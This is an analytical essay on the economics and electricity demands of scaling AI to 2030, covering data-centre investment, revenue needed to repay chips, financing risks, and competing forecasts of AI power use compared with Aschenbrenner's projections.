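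Developers can't lengthen their training runs indefinitely. EPRI reports that run lengths had been growing by 26–50% a year, and even at 26%, a 100-day run would grow to 400 days within six years. Sevilla and colleagues calculated in 2022 that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. Commercial pressure probably sets a shorter limit. Epoch AI cites reports that leading developers had settled on runs of about two months.

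EPRI assumed that training runs would grow to about 200 days by 2030. If runs stayed at 100 days, developers would need clusters twice as large, with twice the power, to keep compute on trend. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, and EPRI acknowledges that its formula cannot predict which they would choose.

Numerical precision is how much detail a chip stores for each number. Developers trained most models with 16-bit numbers, but some have begun using 8-bit numbers for part of the work, which is like rounding to fewer decimal places. In theory, a chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations with the same power, so a full switch would halve the power needed for a given amount of compute. EPRI's lower estimate of efficiency gains, 33% a year, leaves out the switch, while its higher estimate of 52% includes a full doubling from it over five years. The real gain could be smaller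 if rounding makes training less effective or if chips spend more time idle.

EPRI's forecast implies that clusters grow faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and training runs get 10–20% longer each year, clusters must grow 3.5- to 3.8-fold a year. Efficiency gains lower the middle of the forecast from about 50 GW to about 9 GW.

### Whether developers would use less power

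Better efficiency doesn't lower power use if developers use the gains to run more computation, as Aschenbrenner expected them to. If computation per watt improved unexpectedly, he thought the largest cluster would do more work with the same power. EPRI raises a similar objection to its own method, since an efficiency breakthrough could make compute grow faster, especially if a power shortage had been holding developers back.

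A developer could therefore still want 100 GW in 2030. At about 0.2 kW per H100-equivalent, that would power roughly 500 million of them, five times as many as Aschenbrenner projected. Pilz and colleagues' figures for 2030 imply a price of about $32 billion per gigawatt, so buying this cluster would cost about $3.2 trillion, more than ten times as much as the one they project.

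## How much investment would be needed, and could AI revenue repay it?

A $3.2 trillion cluster would take more than five years of global data-centre investment at the 2025 rate. Annual spending has risen steeply since then, and the largest technology companies expect to raise it again in 2027. Investors have supplied the money because they expect AI revenue to catch up with spending. Whether it does depends mainly on how fast that revenue grows and how long the chips stay useful.

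### What companies have spent and plan to spend

Figures for AI investment overlap, so adding them would count some of the money more than once. If OpenAI signs a contract to rent computing from Oracle, and Oracle buys chips to fulfil it, the same money can appear in OpenAI's commitments, in Oracle's capital expenditure and in the IEA's total for all data centres.

The IEA's total is the broadest. Its World Energy Outlook 2026 put global data-centre investment at $565 billion in 2025 and projected about $4 trillion more by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The $4 trillion covers buildings, chips and other electronics, and energy equipment such as transformers, batteries, gas turbines and grids. It averages about $800 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, whereas Aschenbrenner projected $8 trillion for 2030 alone.

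The IEA puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow by another 75% in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that four of these companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They have also raised their full-year spending plans since January.

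| Company | Capex planned for 2026, as of January | Capex planned for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money is unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but only $51.1 billion of it went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business.

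Guidance for 2027 did not include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion, up about 37%. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies is as high as $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report.

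These plans are hard to reconcile with the IEA's total of $4 trillion. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, only about $2.3 trillion remains for the whole world from 2028 to 2030, or roughly $760 billion a year. Excluding Amazon's warehouses and other unrelated spending would increase the remainder, but the IEA's total still implies much slower growth after 2027. The agency expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold the industry back.

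AI developers have mostly rented their computing, so their spending plans appear as contracts rather than capex. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capex in the first half of 2026. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in its stock-market prospectus. Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of that, about 70%, even if it never uses the capacity. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article.

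The cloud companies have also made long-term commitments. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, such as equipment and energy, and had $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Google will record most of this as capital spending or running costs only in later years.

### Railways, telecoms and Apollo

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027 would be dramatic but not unprecedented. He compares it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. He adds that US telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001, and British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 came to about 40% of one year's GDP.

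He scales the Apollo figure of $100 billion to the same share of today's GDP, but adjusts the telecoms figure only for inflation. US prices have not quite doubled since the late 1990s, while US GDP in cash terms has more than tripled. Telecoms investment of about $165 billion a year in today's money was therefore just under 1% of GDP at the time. The cases are easier to compare as yearly shares of GDP. US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion.

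| Investment | Period | Average or peak share of the country's GDP, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo, each | Peak year | 0.4% |
| US telecoms | 1996–2001 | Just under 1% |
| Four largest technology companies | 2026 | About 2.3% |
| Four largest technology companies, if they spend $1 trillion | 2027 | About 3% |
| British railways | 1841–1850 | About 4% |

The four companies also build abroad and spend on things other than AI, so their spending as a share of US GDP overstates how much of the US economy goes into AI data centres. Even so, it has already passed the level of the telecoms boom and is approaching that of the railway boom. Aschenbrenner is right that a country can invest on this scale.

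His other comparisons are weaker because neither is much evidence of how far private investors will fund a single industry. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP each year for two decades, but that includes housing, roads and factories of every kind. Governments borrowed even larger sums during the world wars, but they could raise taxes to repay them.

The railway and telecoms booms also ended in losses for many investors. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, and several large US telecoms companies, including WorldCom, went bankrupt in the early 2000s. The tracks and cables remained useful for decades, which benefited later owners and customers. If AI investment ended the same way, later owners would still have the buildings and power connections, but the chips, which account for most of the spending, would be out of date within a few years.

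### What $1 trillion of data centres would have to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres, with 60% going on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings that last twenty. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life, which they call depreciation. The chips cost $600 billion and lose $120 billion of value a year, while the buildings cost $400 billion and lose $20 billion. Investors also want a return for putting up the money. At 8% a year, that adds $80 billion:

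$120 billion + $20 billion + $80 billion = $220 billion a year

This simple calculation applies 8% to the full $1 trillion every year, although the owners recover part of it as they go. If the owners instead repaid the money like a mortgage, with level payments and interest only on the remaining debt, the data centres would have to earn $191 billion a year. The chips' lifetime affects both figures far more than the buildings' lifetime does.

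| Chip lifetime | Depreciation per year | Depreciation plus 8% of the original cost | Level payments, as on a mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $220 billion | $300 billion | $274 billion |
| 4 years | $170 billion | $250 billion | $222 billion |
| 5 years | $140 billion | $220 billion | $191 billion |
| 6 years | $120 billion | $200 billion | $171 billion |
| 8 years | $95 billion | $175 billion | $145 billion |

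Google's accounts suggest the example is realistic. In the third quarter, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If we use Google's split and assume that servers last six years and buildings 20, the simple method gives $206 billion per trillion.

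A chip may still work after six years but earn very little. If rents fell in step with the 49% yearly gain in computation per dollar from new chips, the rent for an old chip would drop by about a third each year. To recover $600 billion over five years, before any return, the chips would then have to bring in about $228 billion in the first year and only $46 billion in the fifth. With steady rents, they would have to bring in $120 billion every year. A shortage of computing can keep rents for old chips high for a while, but it may end before owners recover their investment.

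Electricity would add little to the cost. At the cost per gigawatt of xAI's Colossus, $1 trillion would buy data centres that draw about 30 GW. Running them at 70% of capacity would use about 184 TWh a year, which would cost roughly $13 billion a year at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour. A shortage of electricity could still delay a project, leaving the owner to pay for chips that bring in no revenue.

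The companies that rent this computing need much more revenue than the data-centre owners do, because they have other costs. Tully reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, about 48% of its $11.6 billion in revenue. If every customer of the $1 trillion of data centres spent the same share of revenue on computing, together they would need about $480 billion a year in revenue to pay the $220 billion plus electricity. A developer with thinner margins could pay for its computing with less revenue. A company that uses its chips to improve its own search engine or advertising would earn its money back through those businesses, and might not report any of it as AI revenue.

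### What the companies earn now

July to September 2026 is the latest quarter with all the main figures available. Some of these figures are more reliable than others, and companies' quarterly results are normally unaudited.

| Business | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Operating loss | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | About $17 billion | $567 million | Company disclosure |
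| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | Not given here | Company results, including non-AI services |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | Not given here | Company results, including non-AI services |

The revenue figures for the two AI developers come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The figures for their losses come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The cloud figures come from the Israeli news site ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

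At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would together receive $108 billion a year in revenue. That would cover less than a quarter of the $480 billion needed for $1 trillion of data centres. But their combined revenue had grown about fivefold in a year, much faster than the annual tripling that Epoch AI reported for leading developers in 2025. Epoch calculated that if revenue kept tripling, these developers would receive hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030.

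If revenue triples every year from now on, OpenAI and Anthropic will reach $480 billion a year around the end of 2027. If it doubles every year, they will reach that level in autumn 2028, and if it grows by 50% a year, in spring 2030. The slowest case would be hard on investors even though the revenue eventually arrives, because chips bought in 2026 would have spent most of a five-year life earning too little.

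Recent results fit both the fast and the slow cases. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, but Hindustan Times reports that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The article attributes much of the slowdown to the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's annualised figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is closer to an estimate of revenue at the current rate than a record of what customers have paid.

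Whether OpenAI can afford its computing contracts depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows. Suppose its revenue is running at $50 billion a year at the end of 2026 and it has to pay the $750 billion over the following four years. If revenue grew 50% a year, OpenAI would receive only about $500 billion in that time, which would not cover the contracts, let alone salaries. If revenue doubled every year, it would receive $1.1 trillion, and the contracts would take about 70% of it. If revenue tripled every year, it would receive $3.6 trillion, and the contracts would take about 20%.

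Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Its operating loss was $8.1 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026. Excluding the cost of paying staff in shares, the company reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the half-year. The half-year figures may not have been audited, because US rules require audits only for the annual accounts in a prospectus.

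Anthropic's finances have improved because revenue has grown faster than the cost of computing. For every dollar it spent on computing, the company received less than 70 cents in revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. However, its largest contracts will add costs in later years, and the $441 billion in commitments it cannot cancel equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

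The cloud businesses seem to earn enough to support their spending so far. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year and Azure's grew by 48%, so their combined annual revenue was about $105 billion higher than twelve months earlier. Google and Microsoft together plan about $370 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If each trillion dollars invested must earn $220 billion a year, those assets would have to earn about $81 billion a year before electricity and staff.

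But the extra $105 billion came largely from equipment bought before 2026, and it has to cover the cost of that equipment too. Google's capex also supports its search engine and other products. Some of the cloud revenue comes from AI developers who pay with investors' money, so it may not last if those developers fail to find enough customers.

### The case for investing

The argument for spending trillions on AI starts from the wages paid for work that AI might take over. Aschenbrenner estimates that white-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and argues that automating even a fraction of their jobs would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus estimates that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of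 economic value in 2025. Economic value is a broader measure than wages, and Anthropic wants investors to believe that its market is large.

Revenue of $480 billion would be only 1.2% of that $40 trillion. But customers will not pay developers everything they save, because they would then gain nothing by replacing staff with AI. Competition between AI developers also pushes prices towards the cost of running the models. If developers could charge 20 cents for each dollar of work their systems did, the systems would have to do $2.4 trillion of work a year to earn $480 billion, or 6% of the $40 trillion. This would require AI to do whole parts of people's jobs on a large scale.

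Repaying all the investment the IEA expects would be harder. At the same rates, $4 trillion of data centres would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year. If developers again charged a fifth of what the work is worth, AI would have to do almost a quarter of the world's knowledge work. The share needed is lower than this, because some of these data centres will do ordinary computing and some older chips will be out of use by 2030. Even with a generous allowance for both, AI assistants that make office workers slightly faster would probably not bring in enough revenue.

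Epoch AI argues that the $200 billion training clusters it projects could be justified if AI significantly raised productivity across the economy, because AI would then be worth trillions of dollars. Developers would have to close the gaps in what models can do and run them cheaply enough for customers to use them widely.

The same institute has built an economic model, called GATE, of how much investment in AI would make sense. In the model, investment buys computing, more computing lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output can pay for further investment. In its simulations, the best choice is to spend far more on AI than companies do today. That result depends heavily on the assumption that enough computing will eventually automate almost every task. Investors who doubt this have good reason to spend less. The institute offers GATE as a tool for exploring assumptions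 rather than as a precise forecast.

Individual companies may also invest because falling behind would cost them more than overbuilding. Amazon, which calls this a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, believes that AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. But if each of the four largest companies expects to win most of the market, together they will build much more than customers need.

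### Slow adoption, falling prices and circular deals

Customers might adopt AI more slowly than data-centre owners need them to. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which PYMNTS puts at 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest have brought in little money so far, although OpenAI has begun to sell advertising. Anthropic's existing business customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Much of this spending is on programming, where AI is unusually good, so growth could slow once most programmers use it. Lawyers and accountants may not increase their spending as quickly.

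Falling prices make revenue harder to predict. If the price of a task halves, customers must buy six times as many tasks for revenue to triple. Google's models now process about four times as many tokens a minute as they did a year ago. Fourfold growth would triple revenue only if the average price of a token fell by no more than a quarter.

Prices for a given task are probably falling much faster than that. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and OpenAI has won back customers partly by cutting prices aggressively. Anthropic warns investors that its customers could move to cheaper models or to open-source ones, which anyone can run. Average prices may not fall as quickly, because customers have been moving to longer and more demanding tasks, which the IEA says can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

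Falling costs can help or hurt the owner of a data centre, depending on their cause. Better software lets existing chips serve more customers, so their owners can cut prices without losing money. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, and thinks this will make the service profitable once it has enough revenue. Better chips hurt anyone who owns the previous generation, because competitors with newer chips can charge less while the debt on the old ones stays the same.

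Circular financing makes it harder to tell how much demand is real. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Deals like this can be sensible, since a supplier may know better than a bank whether the developer is likely to succeed. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing, and Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI. But if the developer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a customer.

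One company's financial trouble could therefore spread to others. Hindustan Times describes OpenAI as a major customer that Oracle, Nvidia and other suppliers rely on. If OpenAI could not pay for all the computing it has ordered, Oracle might be left with unused data centres that it had built for OpenAI, and would order fewer chips from Nvidia. OpenAI is in no immediate danger. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. But the contracts will raise its costs well above their third-quarter level, and it recently reduced both the size of its funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

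### Why the build-out depends on capital markets

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping. The IEA concludes that the investments have now become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets alone. Companies will have to raise large amounts by selling bonds and shares to outside investors. The agency therefore expects the pace of construction to depend on wider economic conditions and on market sentiment, including what investors think AI will earn.

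Free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid its running costs and capex, shows why. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. If the four raise their capex by $270 billion in 2027, to $1 trillion, the $62 billion would cover less than a quarter of the increase. Higher profits could cover some of the rest. Bank of America's higher estimate for the large cloud companies implies a shortfall of about $163 billion.

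Companies have already begun borrowing to fill the gap. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, LaC News24 reports. Companies can also let others own the buildings. Two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas should cost $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to pay 20%. It will then rent the facilities from 2028 and 2029. Other investors will provide the remaining $33 billion or so, which Meta will in effect repay through the rent.

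Borrowing makes the build-out more vulnerable to a loss of confidence. A company that invests its own profits can wait several years for customers to arrive, but one that borrows has to make its payments on time and may need to refinance when lenders are nervous. Higher interest rates also raise the cost. In the $1 trillion example, each percentage point of required return adds $10 billion a year.

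Investors have shifted from rewarding aggressive spending to watching how much cash companies have left, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on Reuters. Google's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported negative free cash flow and promised significantly higher capital spending. Oracle's shares rose almost 11% after it announced plans to limit outside financing. Such reactions give managers a reason to slow construction even while customers are asking for more computing.

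## How much electricity would AI use by 2030?

Most forecasts of AI's electricity use in 2030 are far lower than Aschenbrenner's. The IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026, published in November, projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used 485 TWh in 2025, and in April the agency projected 950 TWh for 2030. The IEA also forecasts that the world will use 33,600 TWh of electricity that year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres would account for about 3%.

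These totals cover everything that runs in data centres, including email, video streaming and company databases. Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's April report, projects that AI-focused data centres, meaning those with large numbers of specialised AI chips, will use 465 TWh in 2030. That is about half of the data-centre total and 1.4% of world electricity. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI would use about 4,250 TWh worldwide in 2030, which equals current US electricity production and is nine times the IEA's projection.

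### Capacity and energy

Some estimates are too high because they confuse power with energy. A data centre's capacity in gigawatts is the most power it can draw, not what it uses on average. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports the IEA's figures for capacity, which are 120 GW today and another 120 GW by the end of the decade. If all 240 GW ran at full power all year, they would use

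240 GW × 8,760 hours = 2,102 TWh

The IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. That is an average of 114 GW, or 48% of their capacity. Assuming they run at full capacity all year would therefore roughly double the estimate, and raise their share of world electricity from 3% to over 6%.

Data centres run well below capacity for several reasons. Owners fill a new building with servers gradually, and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. Servers also draw less power when they have less work to do. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated maximum within a second. Timing explains a small part of the gap, because capacity would reach 240 GW only at the end of the decade. If capacity grows steadily until then, it will average about 220 GW over 2030, and data centres will use about 52% of it.

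Comparisons with whole countries can go wrong in the same way. Tom's Hardware likens 50 GW, the eventual capacity of 93 large AI sites tracked by the IEA, to a second Great Britain. The comparison is fair for peak power, since IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* implies a UK peak of about 45 GW. But running at 48% of capacity, the sites would use only about 210 TWh a year. Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* compares energy instead, reporting that AI data centres could need an additional 350 TWh a year by 2030, more than Great Britain uses annually.

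Estimates that count only the power used by chips can be too low. Epoch AI finds that graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, account for about 40% of the power that AI data centres use. Networking, storage, cooling and other equipment use the rest, so total power is about 2.5 times the GPUs' power.

### Extending the growth of AI capacity

The simplest forecast assumes that the power AI data centres can draw will keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI put their worldwide capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It also estimates that each year AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold and chips become about 40% more energy-efficient. Together, these rates imply that power capacity grows about 2.4-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.4).

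Five years at that rate would bring AI capacity to about 2,200 GW by the end of 2030. Even if data centres used only 48% of it, they would need more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Capacity would reach 960 GW if it doubled each year instead, and about 230 GW if it grew by 50% a year.

This method starts from existing equipment and doesn't require guessing what people will use AI for. But it tends to overestimate, because it leaves out the factories, money and power connections that each further doubling requires. The same growth rate that required a few extra gigawatts in 2023 would require hundreds a year by 2030.

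EPRI and Epoch AI were much more cautious in their 2025 white paper, which projected that AI in the United States would need over 50 GW by 2030, about half of what Aschenbrenner expected a single cluster to draw. The US has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. If it also had half of AI's 30 GW at the end of 2025, reaching 50 GW five years later would take growth of only 27% a year. If data centres with 50 GW of capacity ran at an average of 48% of it, they would use 210 TWh a year. At 70%, which EPRI assumes in one of its estimates, they would use 307 TWh.

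### Counting servers

The IEA estimates future electricity use from the equipment companies are likely to install. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian account of the World Energy Outlook, reports that the most important input to the agency's model is the number of servers sold worldwide each year. Spencer and Singh explain that the model uses industry data on past shipments and industry projections for the next five years. The projections for AI chips matter most, because these chips use so much power.

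Forecasters can turn the stock of servers into electricity use with a simple formula:

energy per year = server capacity × average load × overhead × 8,760 hours

The overhead covers cooling and losses in power equipment. Engineers measure it by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The best large sites have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7. A site with 1 GW of servers, an average load of 60% and a PUE of 1.2 would draw 0.72 GW on average and use 6.3 TWh a year.

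In the IEA's central case, annual shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By 2030, companies add about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres slightly more than triples over those five years, or about 25% growth a year. That use grew by 50% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, AI-focused data centres would use over 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA projects for all data centres.

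The IEA expects slower growth mainly because chips, memory and power equipment are scarce. Counting shipments should work well for the next two or three years, since new chip factories take about two years to start production. After that, the forecast relies on the industry's expectations of its own sales, and it will be too low if manufacturers expand faster than they now plan. It could be too high if companies buy servers that wait months for a power connection. The average load is also uncertain, because companies publish little about how heavily they use their servers.

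The agency tracks the 93 large AI sites by satellite to check its figures against actual construction. Their estimated capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. These estimates show that construction is fast, but they don't measure how much electricity the sites use, because many are still growing.

In the highest case in the IEA's 2025 report, called Lift-Off, data-centre electricity use roughly triples between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. Spencer and Singh now think shortages will keep electricity use closer to the central case over the next few years, even if demand for AI is very strong. They think a surprise is more likely after 2030, once manufacturers have had time to expand.

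### Adding up requests for power

Grid operators keep lists of customers that want a connection, and adding up these requests gives much higher numbers. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. Texas has never used more than 85 GW at one time. Spencer and Singh report that data centres account for about 160 GW of the requests. That is more than the 120 GW of new data-centre capacity that the IEA expects worldwide by 2030.

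The IET reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 GW. In Alberta, Canada, data centre developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

These totals are far too high to use as forecasts. A developer that wants one data centre may apply for a connection in three places and build wherever it gets power first, so the project is counted three times. Some applicants have no customer or financing and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. Many grid operators now require larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should remove some of the weakest requests.

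A list of requests is also a poor guide to when a real project will need power. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate programme to have more than 9 GW of capacity in the US by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. Requests still give a local utility early warning, especially if it can tell which developers have bought land and ordered equipment. Analysts can get more sensible totals by leaving out the less credible projects. Spencer and Singh cite a worldwide list of planned commercial data centres that would at least double existing capacity if developers built them all. The IEA's central forecast is also a doubling.

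### Asking experts

The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity in 2030. US electricity use should grow by close to 2% a year, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. At that rate, it would rise from about 4,250 TWh to about 4,700 TWh in 2030, and a 7.4% share would be roughly 350 TWh.

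This is considerably more than the IEA's figures imply. If the US accounted for half of the 465 TWh that the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres, that would be about 230 TWh, or 5% of US electricity. The experts may be right, since they can allow for developments that a model leaves out, such as a sudden expansion of chip production. But experts on AI may know little about power grids, and many have probably read the same published forecasts, so their median is not fully independent evidence. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, which could make their estimates of its electricity use too low.

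Two other forecasts for the US cover all data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in December 2024 that US data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325–580 TWh in 2028. The laboratory also built its estimate from server shipments, and the range is wide because it was uncertain how many AI servers companies would buy and how they would run them. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report, projected that US data centres would use about 240 TWh (130%) more in 2030 than in 2024, which implies a total of about 425 TWh.

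| Source | What the forecast covers | Year | Electricity use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, reported by Asianet Newsable, November 2026 | All data centres, world | 2030 | About 1,000 TWh | 3% of world use |
| Spencer and Singh, April 2026 | AI-focused data centres, world | 2030 | 465 TWh | 1.4% of world use |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | All data centres, US | 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 6.7–12% of US use |
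| IEA, 2025 | All data centres, US | 2030 | About 425 TWh | 9% of US use |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | AI, US | 2030 | 210–307 TWh from 50 GW | 4.5–6.5% of US use |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI, US | 2030 | About 350 TWh | 7.4% of US use |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI, world | 2030 | About 4,250 TWh | 13% of world use |

### Aschenbrenner's figure

Aschenbrenner's 4,250 TWh a year is an average of 485 GW, enough to run 485 million H100-equivalents continuously at 1 kW each. But if recent efficiency gains continue, each H100-equivalent would need only about 0.2 kW by 2030. At 48% of capacity, 485 million of them would use about 410 TWh a year.

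That estimate covers only the chips shipped in 2030, as Aschenbrenner's table appears to. Adding the less efficient chips from earlier years would bring the total to very roughly 1,000 TWh. This is about twice the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres, so most of the ninefold gap comes from assumptions about efficiency and average load. Electricity use could still be higher if developers used the efficiency gains to run more chips, as Aschenbrenner expects.

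### Efficiency and rising use

The IEA estimates that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy its Gemini models use per prompt fell 33-fold in the twelve months to May 2025. Better chips explain only part of this, because computation per watt improves by 30–40% a year. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Together, these gains cut the energy needed almost fourfold a year. Companies can save more by processing many requests at once, reusing earlier results, storing numbers less precisely and giving easy questions to smaller models.

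AI-focused data centres nevertheless used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the energy per task fell to a tenth while total electricity use rose by half, the number of tasks must have grown 15-fold. Major AI providers reported about three times as many active users as a year earlier, so the average user would have run about five times as many tasks. This calculation is rough because some of the electricity goes to training and the tenfold efficiency gain may not apply to every kind of task.

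Simple chatbot questions cannot account for the increase in electricity use. Google says a typical Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), and OpenAI puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. Spencer and Singh calculate that even at 1 Wh each, ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, which is less than 1% of data centres' current use.

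Other tasks, such as generating videos, need far more energy. So do models that reason at length before answering, and agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human help. Spencer and Singh estimate that the GPUs use about 0.05 Wh when a medium-sized model generates a short text, and about 50 Wh when an agent uses reasoning to complete a task. If one in a thousand text requests became an agent task of this kind, total energy use would double. Agents can also work while nobody is at a screen, so the time people spend using AI no longer limits their demand for computing.

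Lower costs also encourage more use. When the extra use outweighs the savings, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

More efficient AI models reduce electricity use only if chips stand idle or companies order fewer of them. While customers want more computing than the installed chips can supply, any chips freed by a more efficient model are used for other work, and electricity use hardly changes. The IEA can therefore base its forecast on server shipments without knowing exactly what people will do with AI, but the forecast could be too high if efficiency improves faster than demand grows. The agency covers this possibility in its High Efficiency Case, which assumes that smaller models handle more of the work and that people use AI as much as in the central case.

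More efficient buildings can also reduce electricity use, but the savings are limited. Cutting a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 reduces its total energy use by a quarter. A further cut to 1.0, the theoretical minimum, would save only a sixth of the remaining energy. Owners also find it hard to lower an existing site's PUE, because it depends largely on the site's cooling system and location.

### Small world shares, large local ones

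Data centres used less than 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, but Spencer and Singh report shares of 20–30% in some of the states, cities and regions where they cluster. The world share is lower because it includes many countries with hardly any data centres. Sixty per cent of the world's people live in countries that together have 9% of data-centre capacity, while the US, China and the EU have almost 80%.

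A 1 GW data centre running at 48% of capacity uses about 4.2 TWh a year, or about 0.01% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. In Alberta, where peak demand is below 16 GW, the same site at full power would draw power equal to more than 6% of that peak. Spare power in India or Brazil can't supply a data centre in Alberta, so whether a utility can connect the site depends more on its share of local demand.

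Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the increase in world electricity demand that the IEA expects by 2030, because factories, electric cars and air conditioners add much more. In the US, data centres account for about half of the increase, judging by the agency's forecasts for data centres and for total use.

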